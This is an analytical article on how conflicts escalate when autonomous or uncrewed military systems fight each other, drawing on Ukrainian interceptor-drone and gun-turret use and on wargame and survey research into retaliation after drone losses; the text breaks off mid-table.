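# Escalation when autonomous systems fight other autonomous systems

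## What does escalation mean when the opponents are machines?

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a threshold. Strategists developed most of the theory during the Cold War, when the main fear was that a limited clash between soldiers might end in a nuclear exchange. More and more clashes are now between machines. Interceptor drones are built to destroy attack drones in flight, jammers drown out the radio signals that guide weapons, and automated network defences counter automated intrusions. It is unclear whether such fights stay small because nobody dies in them, or grow because machines act faster than people can judge. The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Much of it concerns remotely piloted drones, human error, or simulated crises.

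### Thresholds and who sees them

The definition above follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study that Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, wrote for the US Air Force. The air force asked for the study after a 2004 wargame, a simulated conflict in which players decide how to act, got out of control and surprised both players and organisers.

The amount of destruction is a poor guide to whether a threshold has been crossed. The first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima five months later, yet leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. American submarines did little harm to Japan's merchant shipping at first and eventually ruined the Japanese economy, but no single step along the way changed the terms of the conflict.

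Thresholds exist in people's minds, and the two sides may not share them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners sent Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, however, saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

Richard Smoke, who wrote the Cold War study *War: Controlling Escalation*, instead held that escalation breaches objective limits that both sides understand and respect, according to a summary in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. By that definition, a limit that only one side sees hardly counts. The subjective definition fits clashes between machines better because rivals have few settled expectations about them. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) finds no established norms between the United States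 and China for signalling with autonomous weapons.

Escalation usually happens through action and reaction, though one side can also escalate alone. The best-known metaphor for it is Herman Kahn's ladder, which runs from a minor disagreement up to all-out war and had 16 rungs in a 1962 version and 44 by 1965. The RAND study objects that nobody falls up a ladder, and instead compares escalation to a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom, since going further is usually easier than climbing back.

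Vertical escalation raises the intensity of the fighting, for example through new kinds of weapons or targets. Horizontal escalation widens it, traditionally to new territory. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, also counts moves into another domain as horizontal, so a cyberattack in response to an attack at sea would qualify. The labels overlap when, for example, an army responds to the loss of its drones at the front by bombing a distant drone factory, which is both a new kind of target and a new place.

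### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

How escalation comes about matters more for preventing it than its direction does. In deliberate escalation, a side knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy and break the stalemate. The campaign failed. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

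Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately and, without meaning to, crosses what the other side considers a threshold. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces expelled the North Korean army from the south and kept advancing. American leaders considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that they had missed the warning. Its entry into the war brought two more years of attrition. Historians long assumed that China intervened because the forces were approaching the Yalu River, on its border. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south.

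Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they do little against the other two kinds. A government that does not know it is about to cross a line needs information about where the line is. Reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when and against what they may use force) help prevent accidents. The RAND study warns that these remedies can conflict, because steps that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely. A defence set to fire automatically at anything that approaches could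 have both effects.

When a machine fires, escalation is classified by the intentions of the people who programmed the weapon and switched it on. If the weapon works as they intended but the opponent unexpectedly treats the shot as crossing a line, the escalation is inadvertent. It is accidental if a fault or a wrong identification causes the shot. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a case in between, in which a system with no fault still acts very differently from how its commander would have. "Accidental" is probably the better word for this case, since nobody intended that particular shot. The Forge, however, also calls escalation caused by machine error "inadvertent".

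### The steps of an engagement

An engagement runs through much the same steps, which soldiers call the kill chain, whether people or software carry them out. A sensor detects something, such as a radar echo or a patch of heat. Tracking joins successive detections into a path, with a speed and a heading. Identification establishes what the object is and whose it is. The operator, human or software, then decides whether to fire and with what, and if so, fires. The last step is to assess the result, and if the target is still flying, the sequence starts again.

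All of it may have to happen very quickly. In a hypothetical case from Puscas, an air-defence system at a military base responds eight seconds after detecting a threat.

Software can handle some steps while people keep the rest, and the decision to fire matters most for control. In the first of three arrangements, a person approves each shot, which specialists call being "in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack.

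The nearest official category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which under US policy may engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The category fits only loosely because one approval can cover many shots. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original approval still allows the drones to hunt them down one at a time.

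Under human supervision, the machine acts by itself, but a person "on the loop" can stop it. This arrangement grew out of defence against attacks that leave little time to respond. The US Department of Defense, in policy wording it replaced in 2023, allowed supervised weapons to protect crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets.

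In the remaining arrangement, no person takes part once the weapon is active. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars without an operator. The V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, can reportedly choose and strike its own targets where jamming has cut the radio link.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The American definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes supervised weapons because they can fire without any action by the supervisor. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over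 the use of force", a phrase with no fixed meaning. American policy does not require a person in the loop, and Horowitz (2025) set out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* to correct the widespread belief that it does.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon that can attack autonomously was used that way. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks on convoys and retreating fighters in Libya with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which needed no data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. An opponent under fire may also not know whether a person chose to attack.

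### Remote control is not autonomy

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a remote pilot or software controls it. The literature can blur this distinction. The Forge, for example, counts remotely controlled drones as "automated". A remote pilot, however, is out of danger but still exercises judgement. A study of how governments react to losing a remotely piloted drone can therefore show whether it matters that nobody was aboard, but it reveals little about what happens when software chooses the target.

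The reverse combination also exists. A warship with hundreds of sailors aboard may carry a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, so a clash between two automatic weapons can still kill people.

### From person against person to machine against machine

Traditional escalation theory assumes that people face other people, and that each side tries to guess what the other wants and how much it will risk. But people may also face machines, as when a pilot confronts an autonomous drone or a crewed ship approaches an automatic defence. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND argue that the mix of people and machines on each side could change how a conflict escalates. In the wargame behind their report, players switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve.

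When two uncrewed vehicles fight, the losing side loses equipment and perhaps information, but no crew. Both sides can also react much faster, since neither has to wait for a person to notice and choose. Commanders still decide where to send the machines, and governments still decide what to do afterwards, but there may be no person making decisions during the engagement.

The choice of how to behave then happens earlier, when engineers write the rules or train the software. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training instead of being written by hand, and its makers may struggle to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

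Fixed behaviour can stabilise a confrontation or destabilise it. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that will attack any foreign vessel within a set distance. If the weapons are reliable and the approaching side knows the rule, the blockade works as a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable case. If the weapons are unreliable and the approaching side has not received the warning, neither side knows what will happen. The approaching ships have crews, who can turn back. An autonomous fleet would turn back only if its programmers had known about the limit and allowed for it.

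Machines are also poor at reading intentions. A human pilot may recognise a warning shot as a warning, or guess that an opponent who strays over a border is lost. Wong and colleagues at RAND expect machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This could matter a good deal, because the reassuring evidence about escalation comes from human decisions. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* finds few wars that began without policymakers' authorisation, and Puscas observes that people under great tension have more often than not looked for a way out. It is uncertain how far this record would hold in an engagement without human decisions.

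These differences lead to two opposed expectations. The first is restraint, because a government that has lost only a machine has no dead to avenge and faces less pressure to retaliate. The clash can then end with only expensive hardware lost. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found some support for this expectation in wargames about the loss of remotely piloted drones.

The other expectation is a runaway reaction. Machines respond to each other within moments, and before a person can step in, the fighting grows beyond anything either government chose. Analysts call this hypothetical conflict a flash war, and *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among the dangers that many analysts expect from military AI.

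## How autonomous is drone-against-drone fighting today?

Both expectations concern fights in which machines make the decisions, and few of today's fights are like that. In Russia's war against Ukraine, software flies some interceptor drones to their targets and aims some anti-aircraft guns. But in every case where the human role is known, a person still picks the target or orders the strike. Nearly all the published figures come from Ukrainian ministries, commanders and manufacturers, who have good reason to promote their weapons.

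### Mostly pilots against pilots

Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones between the start of 2026 and 22 October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Nearly 248,000 had fixed wings, nearly 125,000 were multirotors (which hover on several propellers), and more than 35,000 were Shahed-type long-range attack drones. Units record each hit on video in DELTA, the Ukrainian armed forces' command system. Brave1, a state-backed cluster of defence developers, checks the recordings.

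The smaller drones scout and attack near the front, usually flown by a remote pilot. Ukrainian units that specialise in uncrewed systems brought down more than 320,000 of the first 350,000 drones in the tally, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026). Those units fight mainly with their own drones. Most of the machine-against-machine fighting in this war is therefore probably between two people with radio controls, so it is evidence about remote control.

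Autonomy has gone further in the defence against Shaheds, an Iranian drone design that Russia builds under the name Geran. A Shahed carries a warhead over hundreds of kilometres and destroys itself on impact. In the basic version, people enter the target's coordinates before launch, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon system, even though nobody steers it in flight. Some drones are steered as they near the target. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, explained that a drone in an attempted strike on a Kyiv bridge slowed down so that a remote operator or automated guidance could steer it in.

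### One interception, step by step

Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced on 8 June 2026 that a new interceptor system had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region. A member of Brave1 had taken it from prototype to combat in less than a year, according to the news agency РБК-Україна in *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди"* (2026). Fedorov said the technology automated 95% of the process.

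Defending against a propeller-driven Shahed flying towards Kharkiv starts with sensors. The Saab 340, a radar aircraft that Sweden supplied, can track aircraft and missiles 300 to 400 kilometres away when it flies at 6,000 metres. Ground radars have a shorter range because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*, a December 2026 feature from a government-linked outlet, gives ranges of up to 100 kilometres for the Swedish Giraffe and 10 to 35 kilometres for the smaller RADA system. Ukraine's radar coverage has large gaps, which a network of other sensors is meant to help fill.

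Software turns the detections into tracks, which the operator watches on a screen in real time. The operator then picks a target and has to identify it from its track, which is harder because Russia sends decoys along with the armed drones. If the operator judges the target worth an interceptor, he or she orders a strike, which is the last human action in the procedure that Fedorov described.

24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026) counts everything from the interceptor's launch to the destruction of the target as part of the automated 95%. The system guides the interceptor towards the Shahed, recognises the target without help, and homes in on it. People are next involved after the engagement, when Brave1 checks the video of the hit.

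The percentage means little because it could refer to steps, seconds or the operator's workload, and it doesn't show how much the remaining 5% matters. The system still has a person in the loop, since the operator chooses the target and orders the strike. Those decisions are a small part of the work but give the operator most of the control.

The order of events still matters, because the operator approves an attack on a moving mark before software establishes what is there. The pilot of a hand-flown interceptor, by contrast, sees the target through the drone's camera in the last seconds and can still turn away. It is unclear whether the operator of the Kharkiv system can call an interceptor back after giving the order.

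### Two clicks

A month later, the company F-Drones presented another Ukrainian interceptor, LITAVR, as the world's first fully autonomous interceptor of the copter type. According to РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026), the drone needs only a target's coordinates, which can come from any type of radar. It takes off by itself, works out its path, catches up with the target and locks on. A few hundred metres away, it slows down and follows the target until it receives a final command.

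LITAVR's operator clicks "Start" for take-off and "Intercept" to confirm the kill. F-Drones itself calls this a human-in-the-loop design, so "fully autonomous" describes the flight, not the decision to destroy a target. Everything known about LITAVR's performance, including its range of up to 65 kilometres and ceiling above 9 kilometres, comes from the company, which released video from field trials and said in July that combat trials were still to come. Fedorov's statement about the Kharkiv system is somewhat stronger evidence because it concerned use in combat, but he too was promoting a product, and he gave no number of kills.

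LITAVR's second click comes when the interceptor is already close to its target, so the human decision is later than in the Kharkiv system. A propeller-driven Shahed covers about 50 metres a second, so it gets half a kilometre nearer if the operator hesitates for ten seconds. F-Drones advertises that an operator can give the command from anywhere in the world, but the command still needs a working radio link to reach the interceptor, and jamming is one of the main reasons to let a drone finish the attack alone. Once a drone can lock on and follow by itself, removing the wait for the second click is probably a small change to the software.

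### Guns near Kyiv

The human role is least clear for the robotic gun turrets around Kyiv. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced on 4 October 2026 that at least 12 were in place in the city, with eight more planned for the surrounding region. A day later, air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat confirmed that such turrets had already shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5. Donors helped pay for them through the government's fundraising platform, UNITED24 (2026), which calls the turret Sky Sentinel.

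Each turret carries a heavy machine gun. In the interview with NV, Khrapchynskyi said that radar steadily tracks the approaching drone while an optical system uses machine vision to calculate where it will be a moment later. The gun then fires a burst ahead of the drone so that the drone flies into it. This works only at close range, so the turrets stand near power plants and similar sites and fire in the last phase of an attack, when the drone comes down low or slows to aim. Falling wreckage is a danger to people below, and officials have told residents to keep away from windows.

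Khrapchynskyi did not explain whether a person approves each burst. An operator may press a button, as with LITAVR, or the gun may fire by itself under human supervision. Crews may also use both methods, depending on how much time they have. The official announcements focus on artificial intelligence and kills, neither of which shows whether a person approves the firing.

| Step | Kharkiv system (June 2026) | LITAVR (July 2026) | Kyiv turrets (October 2026) |
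|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Sensors and software | Any radar that supplies coordinates | Radar |
| Choice of target | Operator | Operator starts the flight | Unclear |
| Approach | Software | Software | None, because the gun waits for the drone |
| Recognition and aiming | Software | Software | Software |
| Order to strike | Operator, before the flight | Operator, close to the target | Unclear |
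| Basis for the claims | Minister's statement about a combat test | Maker's statement about field trials | Air force confirmation of kills |

The turrets' share in the defence is small so far. The defence ministry credited them with dozens of drones over Kyiv in one month, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*. Across the country, Ukraine shot down 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds in October, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Even if every drone the turrets hit was a jet-powered Shahed, they would account for only a few per cent of that total. The ministry's accounting is also imprecise. Vivdych notes that it credited turrets in a project for private companies with more than 60 targets. Two weeks earlier, it had given the same number for all the private teams together, whatever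 weapons they used.

### Why Ukraine is automating

The clearest reason is the number of attacking drones. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026, an average of more than 200 a day, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Ukraine shot down about 220 in September and October 2022 combined.

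Missiles are too expensive to use against so many drones. A PAC-3, which the American Patriot system fires, costs about $5 million, and a Shahed about $100,000. Firing one PAC-3 at every Shahed launched in October would have cost around $32 billion, while the drones cost roughly $650 million. Interceptor drones are several times cheaper than air-defence missiles, and some are reusable. TechRadar's *Ukraine unleashes a turbojet interceptor built to chase Russian attack drones* describes one, the jet-powered Alexa Spatium, which flies back towards its launch point if it hits nothing.

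Trained pilots are also scarce, because a hand-flown interceptor occupies one from launch to impact and the front needs the same pilots. Ukraine has turned to its companies for help. Mukhina (2026) reports in *To scale up air defense without straining the front, Ukraine enlists business* that nearly 100 have joined a programme to run their own air-defence crews, with interceptor drones and automated turrets, under air force command. An operator who only has to pick a target and give an order needs less training and can move on to the next target sooner.

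Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at around 400 kilometres an hour, which leaves less time to detect and intercept them, the defence ministry noted in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). Ukraine's mobile fire groups, crews who drive to a drone's expected path and shoot at it with machine guns, used to have about a minute to react. Against the faster drones they may have as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*.

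A drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in six seconds. It is roughly twice as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed, but doubling the speed would by itself only cut the minute to 30 seconds. The fall to six seconds suggests that crews also notice the jets later, or that six seconds is the worst case rather than the usual one. In those six seconds, a crew has to see the drone, recognise it, aim ahead of it and fire. A machine that already has the radar track can start aiming at once. If a person must still approve the shot, the approval takes up part of that time, which is why the lack of information about the turrets' operators matters.

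Two new interceptors, however, counter faster drones mainly with a faster airframe rather than more autonomy. Alexa Spatium entered service in August 2026 to hunt the jet-powered Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5. People either load coordinates before launch or steer it in flight, with a camera and an infrared sensor to find the target. The STING S had made its first kills against jet-powered drones by September. Britain's Skyhammer, also jet-powered, relies more on its own equipment and finds Shahed-type drones with a radar in its nose.

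### How many interceptors, and how well they work

Interceptor drones proved effective in combat in 2025 and came into large-scale use in 2026. Combat sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty. Production has spread abroad. Ukraine licensed the design of its Octopus interceptor for manufacture in Britain, where output could reach several thousand a month.

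The kill counts are hard to reconcile. Harasym and colleagues put the interceptors' total at more than 3,500 drones of various types by May. By late August, TechRadar credited one model, the P1-SUN, with 5,000. The defence ministry's figure for the drone units is far higher, at 320,000, and must include many small drones near the front that the lower figures leave out. The ministry also reports 31,000 Shahed kills up to September, but that total combines kills by drone units, mobile fire groups and army aviation, so interceptors could account for most of them or only a modest part.

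Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase* that Ukraine claimed to have stopped close to 90% of attacks in March 2026. Jet-powered drones later arrived in large numbers, and in October the armed forces shot down 89% of conventional Shaheds but only 66% of the jet-powered ones.

The gap has since narrowed. In the week of 22 to 28 November Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds, and Ukraine shot down 871 of them, or 77%, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Jets made up almost 60% of that week's launches but a larger share of the drones that got through. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) puts the number not shot down at 255 jets and roughly 70 drones of other types. On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi,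 put the rate for jets at 80% but told reporters that the remaining fifth was still an awful situation for the air defence forces, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

The figures are not enough to credit automation with this recovery, because the percentage combines the results of fighter aircraft, missiles, gun crews, jammers and interceptor drones. The defence ministry singles out crewed F-16 fighters as highly effective against drones. A dozen turrets and one interceptor system that has only just completed its combat test are too few to raise the national average by 14 points.

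### An arms race at the speed of factories

The most useful evidence from Ukraine about escalation may be how quickly the two sides respond to each other. In one week of May, Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones, and Ukrainian interceptors shot down a high proportion of them. Russian activity then fell noticeably. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and about 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to shrink. By October the number of jet-powered drones was around 4,000, if the official kill total and success rate are both right. Ukraine responded with turrets and faster interceptors.

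Each engagement in this sequence may last minutes or seconds, but each countermove took weeks or months because people had to notice a problem, design a response and build it in quantity. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets.

The two machines in an interception also barely interact. A Shahed on a fixed course does not respond to the interceptor behind it, and no Russian system automatically launches another Shahed when one is lost. Russia changes routes and altitudes, mixes in decoys, and sends small groups of jets to different regions, but as far as is known, planners make those changes between attacks. A flash war would need automatic systems on both sides that react to each other, but an interception over Ukraine has such a system on one side at most.

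These fights also provide little evidence about restraint. Both the interceptor and the Shahed it destroys are uncrewed, but the Shahed was on its way to a city or a power station. Russian strikes of all kinds killed 534 civilians in Ukraine in October 2026, according to a headline on h.ua. Ukraine's leaders respond to the whole campaign, including these deaths, so we can't isolate how they would react to a clash that destroyed only hardware.

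Russia and Ukraine were already in a full-scale war when these weapons arrived, so neither government has to wonder whether the next interception will start one. Ukraine shoots down attack drones over its own territory, and Russia expects to lose many of them. The combat record can show whether software finds and hits a Shahed, but it is little guide to how two governments at peace would interpret an interception over a disputed border. The target there might be a surveillance drone, and the government that lost it would have to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

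## Does losing a machine provoke less retaliation than losing a person?

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had crossed its border from Syria. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions.

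### Remote-controlled restraint

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that losing a remotely piloted drone in a crisis provokes milder retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft, which makes the crisis less likely to escalate. He calls this theory remote-controlled restraint.

One reason losing a machine may provoke less retaliation is that the losing side has less need to weaken its rival. Governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, for example by destroying the missile site that fired. If the next attack would again destroy only a machine, striking the site may not be worth the risk, and a government that holds back looks less weak than it would if people had died.

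Losing a machine also provokes less retaliation because it arouses much less anger than a death. People who are angry about a death want to punish whoever caused it, and they accept risks that they would otherwise avoid. The loss of a machine is easier to deny as well, since the other side has no prisoner or body to display.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges limits to the theory. A government might respond more harshly if it kept losing drones, especially if it had few to begin with.

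### Seven teams and one missile

Lin-Greenberg tested the theory in late 2017 with wargames at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander.

In the scenario, the United States supports a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. With everything else identical, four teams read that the aircraft was a remotely piloted MQ-1 Predator, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died.

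None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. Their proposals included a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, and a show of force near the border. All three teams that lost the crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Players who had lost a Predator joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the discussions support the first mechanism better than the second. Teams talked mostly about preventing further attacks and avoiding a wider war, and nobody used words such as "vengeance". Three of the four drone teams also worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. He recounts in his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled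 Restraint* (2019), that one of them first agreed to destroy the missile site but then settled on a show of force.

The result also looks a little less clear-cut in the dissertation, because one of the three teams that lost a crew decided against punitive strikes and planned to hit only forces that interfered with the recovery.

Seven games are too few for proper statistics, as Lin-Greenberg wrote in *Game of Drones* (2019), but the chance of getting this split by luck is easy to calculate. Suppose three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so random assignment would have put those three in the crewed group one time in 35. If the team with the conditional plan is not counted as recommending a strike, only two teams did, and the chance that both would land in the crewed group is one in seven.

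The games also had nobody playing Katunia, so they show the players' first response but not what Katunia would have done next, and escalation depends on both. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, while in a real crisis civilian leaders would probably have to approve a strike.

The choice of drone may have mattered too. A Predator cost about $4 million, compared with $17 million for the crewed plane, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the United States retire its old Predators. Another said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify a commando raid or a strike on the wreckage.

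### Surveys of officers and the public

The dissertation includes a survey with somewhat more participants, in which Lin-Greenberg told 78 American officers that a rival had shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. Some were told it was a Global Hawk drone, and the rest that it was a crewed U-2. They chose among five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. After the loss of the drone, 21.1% (four of 19) chose the airstrike, compared with 57.1% (12 of 21) after the death of a U-2 pilot. When shows of force are included, 37% wanted a military response to the loss of the drone and 81% to the death of the pilot.

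The whole crew always died in the wargames, so the results could not separate the effect of a death from the effect of having someone aboard. The survey made this possible because some officers read that American forces had rescued the U-2's pilot. Six of those 19 officers still chose the airstrike, only two more than chose it when the drone was lost.

Lin-Greenberg's survey of 1,609 members of the American public gives firmer support. Between 6% and 10% chose the airstrike after losing a drone, depending on whether the rival was militarily strong or weak. That rose to 15% to 17% when a pilot was rescued and 24% to 30% when a pilot died. Putting a pilot in danger therefore seems to matter even if the pilot survives. *Wargame of Drones* reports the same pattern among 158 officers.

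Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) asked similar questions in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One question was whether a country that had lost an aircraft over disputed territory should shoot down the rival's next military plane, crewed or not. Among 259 Americans, 23% approved of shooting it down if the lost aircraft was a drone and 64% if it was crewed.

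The difference was not statistically significant among 263 Indians, who were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the long dispute over Kashmir may have accustomed Indians to cross-border clashes. The respondents were volunteers from an online platform, so they may not represent either country. Still, the result is a reason for caution in applying the other evidence to other countries, because most of it comes from Americans.

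In the CNAS survey, people with military service were also more willing than others to escalate over a drone. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, in which officers chose an airstrike after the loss of a drone at least twice as often as the public did. One lieutenant colonel told him that whether the aircraft had a crew should make no difference to the policy response.

### What governments have done

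The two Turkish shootdowns come closest to a natural experiment because they involved the same two governments and happened only weeks apart. But the jet was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in that period, so repetition may explain some of Russia's anger. Russia could also deny that the drone was its own, which it could not do with a dead pilot.

In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Donald Trump remarked that nobody had been aboard and that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". The American news programme The World, in *ladder theory part i* (2022), credits the absence of a crew with preventing a broader war. But the United States still came close to a military strike. The Forge recounts that Trump ordered one on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. He reportedly thought it would be out of proportion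 to the loss of a machine, which fits that explanation. The United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter tried to dump fuel on the sensors of a remotely piloted American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and collided with it. The United States lost the drone, protested, and did not strike back. This supports the idea of restraint, but The Forge uses the same incident to argue the opposite, suggesting that Russian commanders probably allowed such reckless flying because they knew no American could die.

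A clash in February 2018 fits the theory less well. An Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria, and Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then downed an Israeli F-16. Although the pilot survived, Israel attacked Syria's air defences and reportedly destroyed more than half of them, according to Alnajar's review of Lin-Greenberg's later book on drones. The harsh response to the loss of the jet is consistent with the surveys. But the first strike came from Israel, which had shot down Iran's drone. Remote-controlled restraint is a theory about the side that loses a machine, so it gives no reason to expect restraint from a country that an armed drone has just entered.

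Countries seem quicker to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. NATO members typically tried to shoot down the Russian drones that entered their territory in 2025. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO forces intercepted them without trying to bring them down, as Dizikes (2025) reports in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The incident led to the expulsion of a Russian diplomat. Pakistan likewise shot down an Iranian drone in June 2017, though it had spared the few crewed Iranian aircraft that had strayed across the border before. Iran did not comment publicly on the loss.

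### More incidents, but milder ones

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. He writes that they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", because a leader can now send or shoot down a drone where the only options used to be doing nothing or risking lives. In 1960, for example, the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers, which wrecked a summit between the two countries' leaders. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone.

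One objection is that provocations become more likely when only machines are at risk. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks when they don't bear the consequences. Lin-Greenberg accepts the point, and his own research provides some of the best evidence for it. He asked 78 officers what they would do about an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base and ignoring radio calls. 51.3% would have shot it down if it was a remotely piloted drone, but only 10.3% if it had a pilot on board.

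In a matching wargame, teams that faced a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, was defecting or had a broken radio, and they planned to respond in stages. Teams that faced a drone were quicker to assume hostile intent and often skipped the stages. A fighter pilot on one team pointed out that warning shots have little effect when nobody is aboard to see them.

*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the American research organisation CNA, covers remotely piloted and autonomous systems, mainly at sea and short of war. CNA expects these systems to make deliberate escalation more likely, because they give governments new options and put no crew in danger. It also expects more inadvertent escalation, because rivals have not agreed which acts against a machine count as escalation. In 2016, for example, China seized an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to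 navigation. The United States replied that the drone was a vessel with sovereign immunity. Agreements on how to handle encounters might settle such questions in advance.

A malfunctioning vehicle may also enter sensitive waters or attack by accident, and a crew that meets a foreign drone may not know how their orders apply to it. CNA nevertheless agrees with Lin-Greenberg that governments face less pressure to retaliate for a loss without casualties, and adds that such a loss requires no rescue. The Forge criticises CNA's analysis as largely conceptual.

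A lower chance of retaliation per incident reduces the expected number of retaliatory strikes, while more frequent incidents increase it. The expected number is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one leads to a strike. Suppose that chance is a tenth as high for a drone as for a crewed aircraft. If drones cause five times as many incidents, the expected number of strikes halves (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). If they cause ten times as many, it stays the same, and if they cause 15 times as many, it rises by half (15 × 0.1 = 1.5).

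The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, and the surveys imply a smaller benefit:

| Who answered, and what they approved | After losing a drone | After losing a crewed aircraft | Increase in incidents that cancels the benefit |
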